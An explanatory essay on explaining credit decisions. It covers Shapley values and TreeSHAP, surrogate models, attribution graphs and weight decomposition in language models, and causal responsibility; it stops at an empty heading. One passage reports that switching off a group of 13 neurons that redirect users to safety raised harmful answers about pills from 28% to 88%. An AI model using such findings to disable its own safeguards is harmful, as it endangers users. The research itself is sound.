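With 100 features, the formula has 2⁹⁹ terms for each score, about 6 × 10²⁹. The TreeSHAP algorithm, from Lundberg and colleagues, computes the same scores for a tree ensemble without listing every term.

The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. A boosted ensemble's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, so its average output and every difference in the Shapley formula are also sums over the trees. A program can therefore compute the Shapley values for each tree separately and add them up.

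At each split in a tree, the program follows the applicant's branch if the feature being tested is known. Otherwise it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Many sets of known features have the same effect at a given leaf, so instead of treating them separately, the program goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D, the running time grows as T·L·D² instead of T·L·2ⁿ. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

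### The score and the decision

This is consistent with the finding of Bassan and colleagues that computing a Shapley value is #P-hard for an ensemble of trees. TreeSHAP explains the total score, while the hardness result is about the decision, which the model makes by comparing the total with a cut-off or counting votes. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) points out for a related family of models that this last step is not linear, so the shortcut of adding up results from individual trees no longer works.

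*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for tree ensembles, several versions of the Shapley value can be computed in polynomial time when the output is a summed score but are intractable when the output is a class. In a random forest, these values can therefore be computed efficiently for the share of trees that vote for refusal, but not for whether that share is a majority.

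The two kinds of attribution can also differ. Suppose a lender awards 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings and 2 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 4. Each feature is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others. An applicant with all three has 7 points, compared with an average of 3.5. The score attributions are half of each feature's points, so 1.5 for the job and 1 each for the savings and the guarantor.

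For the decision, however, the job counts no more than the other two features, because any two of the three reach 4 points. Half of all applicants are approved. Learning that this applicant has any one of the features raises the chance of approval to three quarters, learning of a second makes approval certain, and learning of the third adds nothing. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore the average of these increases, (1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 = 1/6.

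If the lender moves the cut-off, the score attributions stay at 1.5, 1 and 1, but the decision attributions do not:

| Points needed | What approval takes | Job | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any two features | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 | The job and one other | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 6 | All three | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Suppose the cut-off is 4 and the lender refuses a borrower who has no steady job, savings or guarantor. Her score attributions are −1.5 for the job and −1 for each of the others, so a certifier who took them as reasons for the decision would approve a letter that gave the missing job as the main reason. She finds a job, applies again with 3 points, and is refused again. Savings and a guarantor together would have got her the loan without the job. The missing job lowered her score the most, but it did not do the most to cause the refusal, and a fast, exact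 calculation of the score attributions is no evidence that it did.

### What "absent" means

The formula needs the model's average output when some features are unknown, but a model can't run on half an application. Something has to fill the gaps, and researchers disagree about what. There are three common choices:

- **Baseline:** use the values of one reference applicant.
- **Interventional:** take the missing values from records in a background dataset, whether or not they fit the values already known, and average the results.
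- **Conditional:** average only over cases that match the known values.

Even after the method is chosen, changing the background data can reorder the scores for the same applicant and model. The earlier applicant has a job, savings and a guarantor, which score 3, 2 and 2 when she is compared with a reference applicant who has none of them. If the background is instead a population in which half have each feature, the scores are 1.5, 1 and 1. If 90% of that population have a steady job, the job's score falls to 0.3, moving it from first place to last.

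American lenders already face a form of this choice. For a simple scorecard, a factor's interventional Shapley value is the applicant's points on that factor minus the average points in the background. The two methods that the Regulation B commentary accepts for picking reasons therefore correspond to two choices of background.

The conditional version can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model gives 2 points for living in a certain district, half the population lives there, and the residents all share a nationality that nobody else has. The interventional scores for a resident are 1 for the district and 0 for nationality. The conditional scores are 0.5 each, because the district can be inferred from nationality. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example in which an unused feature scores as high as one the model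 uses.

Someone checking the claim "the model never uses nationality" needs the interventional version, while an investigator looking for indirect discrimination might reasonably prefer the conditional one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) is more critical. It argues that the versions give such different results that the proof that the Shapley value is unique is "meaningless" as an argument for any of them.

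The original form of TreeSHAP, now called path-dependent, matches neither the interventional nor the conditional version when features are correlated. Two popular boosting libraries, XGBoost and LightGBM, use it. Suppose a model approves only applicants with both a high income and savings. Of 100 past applicants, 40 had both, 40 had neither, 10 had only the income and 10 had only the savings. One tree could split on income first and another on savings first, and both would make the same decision on every application.

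For an approved applicant, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives income 0.45 and savings 0.15 in the first tree, and the reverse in the second. In the first tree, when only the income is known, TreeSHAP estimates the chance of savings from the high earners, 80% of whom have them. When only the savings are known, it estimates the chance of a high income from all applicants, 50% of whom have one. The interventional scores are 0.3 for each feature in both trees.

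Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), who work for the lender Discover Financial Services, built two such trees in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* and found that the top-ranked feature differed for a non-negligible part of the data. Such a difference could change the main reason a lender gives in a refusal letter. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent scores can stay wrong however many records there are.

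The interventional form of TreeSHAP avoids this dependence on the tree's layout, but its running time grows with the size of the background dataset. According to Liu and colleagues, the standard software uses at most 100 background records. With a random sample of that size, the job's score of 1.5 in the lender's example has a standard error of 3 × √(0.25/100), or 0.15. Two examiners with different samples would get slightly different scores, which could change the order of closely ranked features. Newer algorithms can handle larger background datasets.

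Retraining can also change the ranking of features. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models trained on credit card defaults in Taiwan and found that the rankings of the strongest and weakest predictors were fairly stable, while those in between varied a lot. The study advises lenders to scrutinize unstable features more closely before using them in explanations to customers.

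A certifier can still check a Shapley score. If the claim specifies the output, the version and the background records, a second examiner with the model can recompute the score. A claim such as "Income contributed 0.45" is incomplete without these details.

### High scores for irrelevant features

A more basic objection is that even an exact Shapley value can misrepresent which features a decision depended on. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature belongs to no irreducible contrastive reason either, so it is never needed to secure the decision or to reverse it. They argue that a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

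One of their examples has four yes/no features. In lending terms, a bank approves every existing customer and judges new customers on three other facts, refusing three of the eight possible combinations. The bank approves one new customer but would refuse her if any one of her three facts were different. The only irreducible sufficient reason for the approval is therefore all three facts together. Being a new customer is irrelevant, since she would also have been approved as an existing one. Yet that feature scores −0.172, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.120 scored by each of the three relevant facts.

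This happens because the score is an average over the orders in which the facts can be learned. Across all sixteen combinations, the bank approves 81%. Learning first that she is a new customer lowers this to 62.5%, a drop of 18.75 percentage points. Learning it after one or two of the other facts lowers the approval rate by 25 points, and learning it last doesn't change the rate, because the other three facts already guarantee approval. The average of 18.75, 25, 25 and 0 is 17.2. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to this kind of averaging, which counts sets of features that should play no part in explaining the decision.

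The original score's minus sign correctly shows that being new counted against her, since it made approval less likely before the bank knew the rest. But the score measures a change in expectations, and people who read "most important feature" on a chart usually want to know what the decision depended on. If a certificate called her being new the most important factor in the approval, most readers would wrongly conclude that the approval depended on it most.

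Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one, as in the example, in just over 1,500 of about a million combinations of function and input. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so the results on six public datasets are more informative. On those datasets, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3% to 59% of inputs. These figures assume that all inputs are equally likely, which is not true of loan applicants.

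*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges the objections that the early counterexamples might have been picked from a small number of cases and that they treat classes as if they were numbers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) addresses the first objection by proving that the misranking occurs in functions of any number of yes/no features.

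*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) addresses the second with a tree that predicts a number. The tree returns 1 whenever the first feature is "yes". If the first feature is "no", it returns 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when the second is "no". For an input with two yeses, the first feature alone fixes the output at 1. But revealing that feature first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so the first feature scores 0, while the irrelevant second feature scores 0.25. The problem therefore affects models with numerical outputs as well as those that output decisions.

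Published defences of the original scores are thin. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote one in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that cites SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries reported in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. A method may well help researchers find promising variables without explaining individual decisions faithfully, but only faithfulness matters for a letter to a borrower. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) challenges defenders to identify families of models for which the scores provably do not mislead.

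The critics argue for keeping the Shapley formula but changing what goes into it (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, *The Explanation Game*, 2025). In the corrected scores, v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 if it is not, instead of an average output. The new customer's status then scores 0, as it should, and the other three facts score a third each. In the tree that predicts a number, the first feature scores 1 and the second 0.

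These corrected scores are harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved in 2024 that the task is NP-hard even for some types of model whose original Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it accepts a set of features as sufficient if no record in a sample contradicts it, which is far weaker than a solver's guarantee. If only one record in the sample has an income of exactly €31,417, that income alone would count as a sufficient reason because no other record could contradict it.

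The 2026 overview compares nuSHAP with the original tool by measuring how well their feature rankings agree, where 1 means the top features match perfectly. Average agreement for boosted trees on three datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether the original scores kept their signs. The overview concludes that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, although agreement reached 0.84 for a single decision tree on one dataset. Low agreement was expected because the tools measure different things, but it means a lender could change the reasons in its letters by switching tools.

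### Models that imitate the ensemble

A developer can also train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the ensemble's outputs, and explain that instead. A small tree or a short scorecard is easy to read, and an examiner can measure how often its outputs match the ensemble's. However, matching 95% of the outputs does not mean that the surrogate's reasons are 95% right.

Suppose an ensemble refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants because they live in certain postcodes. The surrogate refuses the 200 applicants with high debts, and 175 people are in both groups. The models agree on 175 refusals and 775 approvals, or 95% of all cases. But the surrogate gives the wrong reason for all 175 shared refusals. If those applicants paid off their debts, the surrogate would predict approval for all of them, but the ensemble would still refuse them.

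The agreement rate can be even less informative when refusals are rare. If the ensemble refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone matches its decisions 95% of the time but explains none of the refusals.

Measuring agreement on refusals alone would expose the second surrogate but not the first, which matches 87.5% of them. A better test would change one feature at a time. An examiner who lowered the debt figures and ran both models again would soon find that they disagree. Ordinary records can't replace this test because few of them combine a refused postcode with low debts, the combination on which the two rules differ.

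Liu and colleagues similarly warn that fitting a surrogate tree to another type of model, in order to use a fast tree method, adds another approximation. This creates the same difficulties as using a model to learn about the real world, including uncertainty about feature combinations that the data do not cover.

A surrogate that matched the ensemble on every possible input would have the same sufficient and contrastive reasons. Its path-dependent TreeSHAP scores could still differ, as they did for the two trees that tested income and savings in opposite orders, and its internal components could be entirely different from the ensemble's.

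## How a language model spreads one computation over many parts

Researchers build surrogates of language models too, but they train them to match the model's intermediate results, layer by layer, because they want to explain its internal components. They need a surrogate because the model's own heads and neurons are hard to explain directly. Unlike the three models in the loan vote, these parts build on one another's results.

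Most neurons also can't be named for a single function. A model that checks income can fairly be called "the income model", but a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call such neurons polysemantic and give superposition as a likely cause. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share neurons.

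### Three concepts in two dimensions

The smallest case has three concepts and two neurons. Suppose part of a model that drafts loan recommendations keeps track of whether a passage concerns a debt, an employer or a nationality. If there were only two concepts, each could have its own neuron. With three, the fairest arrangement is to space them evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart. (For simplicity, let a neuron's activity be negative as well as positive.)

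- Debt: (1, 0)
- Employer: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Nationality: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later component can test for a concept by multiplying the two activities by that concept's two numbers and adding the products. If the passage concerns only a debt, the reading for debt is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for employer is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for nationality is also −0.5, although the passage mentions neither. Researchers call these false readings interference.

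| Concepts in the passage | Debt reading | Employer reading | Nationality reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Debt and employer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A component that treats negative readings as zero gets the top row exactly right. With two concepts, it detects the correct pair at half strength, but if one is twice as strong as the other, it misses the weaker one. With all three, the concepts cancel out and the information is lost.

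The model can tolerate this interference if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is rarely in use. If three concepts each occur independently in 1% of passages, two or more coincide in 0.03% of passages, compared with half of all passages if each concept occurs half the time. Concepts also interfere less in larger models. In a state of 768 numbers, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.04, compared with 0.5 for three evenly spaced directions in a plane. Such a state can therefore hold far more than 768 concepts with only slight interference between any two.

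Concepts are harder to identify for an examiner who looks at one neuron at a time than for the model. The first neuron's activity is 1 for a debt and −0.5 for either of the other concepts. If it is 0.5, the passage might concern a debt and an employer, a debt and a nationality, or a weakly represented debt alone. The second neuron is positive for an employer and negative for a nationality. A developer could truthfully state that no neuron in this model stands for nationality, even though the model stores nationality and any later component can recover it.

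Neurons can still be useful for explanation. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace computations directly through neurons, and they cite earlier work in which circuits made of neurons were about as sparse as those built from learned features. But they group the neurons before trying to say what any of them do.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which learned features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed their version on an 18-layer research model. In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

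The researchers begin by training a replacement for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has a large stock of features at each layer, whose activities a depend on the token's running state x:

a = JumpReLU(W · x)

W is a learned table with one direction per feature, and JumpReLU sets any reading below a learned threshold to zero. Each feature can add to the output of its own layer and every later layer. Training pushes the features' combined output towards that of the original neurons and penalizes having many features active at once. In the example with three concepts, three features with the right directions and a threshold of zero would turn the activities (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), giving each concept its own feature. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages on which it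 is active and looking for what those passages have in common.

The transcoder replaces only the neurons. The attention heads stay, and the researchers freeze each head's weights at the values they had on this prompt, along with the factors that rescale the state. The effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple multiplication. If feature s has activity a and the connection from s to t has weight w, the arrow from s to t has strength

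A(s→t) = a · w

and the arrows into t add up to its input. For one prompt, freezing gives a language model a property that a boosted ensemble has on every input: the contributions can be listed and summed.

The features never reproduce the neurons perfectly, so the researchers add the missing amount back at each layer as an error term. The output then matches the original model's exactly. The error terms would produce this match with any set of features, so it is not evidence that the features are good. Error terms have arrows leading out but none leading in, and nobody can label them.

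Next, a program works out how much each feature influenced the output. It expresses each arrow's strength, ignoring its sign, as a share of the total strength of all the arrows into the same place. It then multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths. Suppose the features that promote the word "Austin" supply 50% of the output's input, and the Texas features supply 40% of the input to those "Austin" features, plus 10% of the output's input directly. The influence of the Texas features is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1, or 30%. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the program prunes the features and arrows with the least influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes (features, words, error terms and outputs) and 99.8% of the arrows.

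The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, because a feature is often narrower than the concept they have in mind. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature active on all twelve. In the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". "Dallas" also leads directly to "Austin".

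These findings describe the replacement. To test whether Haiku itself works this way, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in it. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

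The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model passes through a state on its way to a capital. Other results of this type are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct arrow, so only effects further along are a real test. They also often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activity to change an answer, and they usually reported the layer where the effect was largest. Such a test demonstrates that a feature can control the answer, but not how much it contributed at its normal strength. (Other components may also compensate for the change.)

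### How much the 2025 graphs captured

Without the error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, which would have been easier to match. The interpretability company Goodfire got a similar figure, 59%, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. The features are meant to reproduce neuron outputs, and their average error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

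Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much error terms matter within a graph. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and words rather than error terms, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the words of the prompt. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score 0.61. The replacement score is lower because error enters at every step. If a fifth of the input at each step is error, a two-step path keeps only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the influence.

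Pruning costs more. The researchers count everything that they prune as error, and for a prompt that asks the 18-layer model to finish an acronym, they report:

| Share of influence that pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person could check a diagram with 27 nodes in an afternoon, but it would leave 42% of the input unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. Both they and Lindsey's team also publish simplified diagrams, which are even smaller. *Circuit Tracing* gives no score for these because the researchers deliberately left out routine parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a sum.

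The researchers also checked whether influence in the graph predicts what happens in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. A broader test compared how the original model and the error-corrected replacement responded to the same change. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so claims about short chains of influence are safer than claims about long ones.

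Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples are successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. If loan recommendations resembled their prompts, an examiner who picked refusals at random would learn little from about three out of four graphs.

Many failures come from the frozen attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the attention head picked out "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question on the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the letter "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't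 show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. A graph of a loan recommendation could fail in the same way, by tracing "refuse" to the line on job history without showing why the model settled on that line.

Error terms can also hide the part of a graph that researchers need. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in garbled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so they could not find out which part of the request had triggered the refusal. Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features unless a researcher adds them by hand, even when an answer depends on a feature being off. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which the names of well-known people suppress. When the model answers a question about a famous athlete, the graph omits part of the cause because those features are inactive.

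### Shortcuts in the replacement

A replacement model can match the original's output at every layer but compute it differently. Suppose one layer of a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later layer turns "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could learn a feature for each step. But since its features can write to many layers, it could also learn a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the earlier layer and "Austin" to the later one. Both versions reproduce both layers, but training penalises active features, so it favours the single feature. The resulting graph would have only a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin". Swapping Texas for California would then change the original model's answer but not the replacement's.

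*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose true mechanism is known. The transcoders rewrote multi-step computations as sums of one-step computations that gave the same results. The LessWrong version of the study reports that common sparsity penalties can encourage this, and gives preliminary evidence that different kinds of transcoder can imply sharply different circuits in real language models.

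Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a mild case of this. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path through a chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed that chain into features at the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps the model takes. On the Dallas prompt, the graph included the intermediate step, and the Sacramento test confirmed it. If the step had been missing from the graph, that would not have been evidence that Haiku skipped it.

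### Splitting the weights instead

Another approach avoids the replacement by dividing up the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each of a model's weight matrices, its tables of learned numbers, as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, produces an output in one direction, u, in proportion to how much of the incoming activity lies along another direction, v. If the activity is perpendicular to v, the piece outputs nothing. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate concepts in superposition.

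A matrix can be split into a sum in endless ways, and training has to pick a useful one. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token, and training rewards it for marking as few as possible. The model's output must stay the same when the unmarked pieces are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both has no effect, so a laxer test might count them as unused. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so the stricter rule counts both as needed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers test random ones and also run an adversarial search for the most damaging.

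They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It yielded 9,972 active pieces, and the model needed about 205 of them for each token. Many had recognisable roles. In the attention layers, a piece typically spans several heads, which suggests that a single head is no more natural a unit than a single neuron. For instance, one pair of pieces detects the word "it" together with a verb such as "is". Transcoder graphs do not split up attention this way. Bushnaq and colleagues note that Kamath and colleagues extended such graphs to attention in 2025 but did not find units that spread across heads.

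With all the pieces in place, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. With only the pieces marked as needed for each token, it did about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. The result also depends on how hard one looks for damaging removals:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original's predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
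| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of zero would mean identical predictions. After 160 steps, the adversarial search had found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, because such a search can exploit faint interference that never matters in practice, but they say they don't know how much robustness is enough. They also doubt the faithfulness of circuits that other methods have found by removing parts without an adversarial search. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they report that this search seemed important for identifying which pieces mattered.

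Superposition also remains. Some pieces seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activity pointed strongly along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way, much like the neuron that was positive for an employer and negative for a nationality. To test their understanding, the researchers rewrote one piece by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with less disturbance elsewhere, and the researchers describe their hand edit as a cherry-picked example.

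In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. They tie each piece of a weight matrix to the learned features it reads or writes. Without this constraint, they argue, many different decompositions would be possible. They recovered mechanisms behind a well-known circuit that predicts which of two people a sentence should name next.

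### Influence without the function

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs, with pieces of weight matrices as the nodes, and they acknowledge that these graphs are incomplete. An arrow's strength measures how much one node influenced another on this prompt. It does not specify the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

Suppose one component multiplies its two inputs and another adds them and subtracts one. When both inputs are 1, both components output 1, and a slight change to either input changes both outputs by the same amount. An attribution graph built from such changes would have identical arrows for the two components. But if both inputs were 3, the first component would output 9 and the second 5. Someone who had only the graph could not predict the output for an applicant with different figures.

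The arrows can also misstate how much one part influences another. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an attention head with a saturated softmax, meaning that nearly all its weight is on one token. If the scaled comparisons for two tokens are 10 and 0, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005. A slight change to the first comparison changes the first token's weight by only about 0.000045 times as much. An attribution that multiplies the comparison by this sensitivity gives 10 × 0.000045, or 0.00045. Suppose one earlier component supplied the whole 10. Without it, both comparisons would be 0 and the weights would be equal, so the first token's weight would fall by 0.5. The attribution is about 1,100 times too small, and pruning might well remove a component that the head's choice depended on entirely.

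Ameisen and colleagues avoid this mistake by freezing the attention weights, but their graph then has no arrow to the head's attention pattern.

### Automatic labels and larger models

Neuronpedia, an online platform for attribution graphs, reported in 2025 that research groups at several organisations had replicated the method. It remained laborious, since a researcher can take one to two hours to group and label the features of one graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature from example texts and then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

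Patel and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The program produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three it missed relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph had none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found. Patel and colleagues also ran the program on 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and had another model pick the ten most interesting graphs for a person to read, of which two seemed worth reporting.

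Arora and colleagues group neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by which words of the prompt drive them and which outputs they promote. They score each group's label by how well a second language model, given the label, predicts the neurons' behaviour. Labels written by a model did about as well as an expert's at predicting which words drive a group (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better at predicting the group's effects on the output (0.81 and 0.65). These scores can show that a label fits its group, but they don't measure what the graph left out.

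Their most practical result concerns a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about pills. The program found a group of 13 neurons and labelled it as redirecting the user to safety. When the researchers switched the group off, the share of harmful answers rose from 28% to 88%, although more answers were also incoherent.

These studies mostly use models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, though Arora and colleagues repeated some analyses on one with 32 billion. There is less published evidence for the largest models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods the company experimented with as practical tools in its alignment assessment. This suggests that the method is usable on a frontier model, but telling whether it works better there than on Haiku would require a success rate or a completeness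 score.

### Claims that a graph can support

Suppose the bank's language model recommends refusing an applicant, and the graph for that prompt has a strong path from features labelled "frequent job changes" to the word "refuse". An examiner suppresses those features in the original model, and the probability of "refuse" falls from 80% to 30%. She can certify that result if she records the prompt, the features, the layers and the strength of the intervention, so that a second examiner with access to the model could repeat it.

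To certify that job changes contributed to the refusal, the examiner also has to trust the features' label. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled features even in simple addition, where they could check every case. They had mistaken a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that detects sums ending in 5. The examiner could reduce this risk by editing the job history in the application and checking that the features respond as they should if the label is right.

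She could not certify that job changes were the main reason. At the default level of pruning, 30% of the input in the acronym graph came from error terms and discarded nodes, and the frozen attention may hide a larger influence than any shown in the diagram. She also could not certify a rule such as "the model refuses applicants with more than two jobs in a year", because the graph does not contain the function that links job changes to refusals.

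The claim that the model never uses nationality is harder to certify. Nationality can be missing from a graph even if it influenced the decision, because it may sit in an error term, have fallen below the pruning threshold, have acted through attention or have switched another feature off. Looking at the connections between features in general, without any particular prompt, is not enough either, because superposition creates connections that the model never uses. Ameisen and colleagues examined about 150 million tokens of text and found that many of even the strongest connections join features that were never active together. A strong connection from "nationality" to "refuse" might therefore never affect a decision. But a single real application would disprove the claim if suppressing the nationality features turned a refusal into an approval and those features were labelled correctly.

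## Why removing a part does not show what it did

When the examiner suppressed the job-change features, the probability of "refuse" fell, which was evidence that those features affected the recommendation. If the probability had stayed at 80%, she might have concluded that they had no effect. In this type of test, called ablation, researchers remove or overwrite a component, run the model again and see how the output changes. A developer could switch off a set of components linked to nationality, get the same refusals as before, and claim that those components do nothing.

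A part can contribute to an effect even if removing it changes nothing. This happens in cases of overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the same effect, so removing them one at a time misses all of them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interpretability researchers often take for granted that removing a cause changes the effect, and overlook pitfalls like this one.

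### Two fires and a unanimous vote

The same problem arises in an old legal case in which two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire could have destroyed. Under the usual legal test, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened but for that act. Either fire would have burned the house without the other, so by this test neither was a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts hold both people liable anyway. They also impose liability when there are three factors and any two would have been enough, which is the structure of the unanimous loan vote.

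Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, published in 2004, offer a measure that handles such cases. They count a vote as a cause if it would become decisive after some change to the other votes. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed, the vote's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

In the loan vote, one other model has to switch to "no" before the income model's vote becomes decisive, so k is 1 and each of the three models has a responsibility of 1/2. If the vote were two to one for "yes", each "yes" would already be decisive and have a responsibility of 1, while the "no" would have a responsibility of 0. In the forest where 270 of 500 trees refused an applicant, 19 of those trees would have to switch to approval before the vote of another refusing tree became decisive, so each of the 270 has a responsibility of 1/20.

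These numbers are not shares of the result, since the three halves add up to 1.5 and the 270 twentieths to 13.5. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not behave like a probability. But it does distinguish the income model from an idle part, which ablating one part at a time cannot do. Computing it requires a search for the right changes. The search is easy when all votes count equally, but Chockler and Halpern prove that in general it means answering a series of questions in Σ₂ᴾ, the class that includes finding the smallest sufficient reason.

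The two fires burned together, but sometimes one cause acts before the other. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have broken, even though her rock broke it. To identify her throw as the cause, we have to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and then remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, and her responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern admit that this may be an unreasonable situation to consider, since it requires Billy to throw accurately and miss.

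### Direct and total effects

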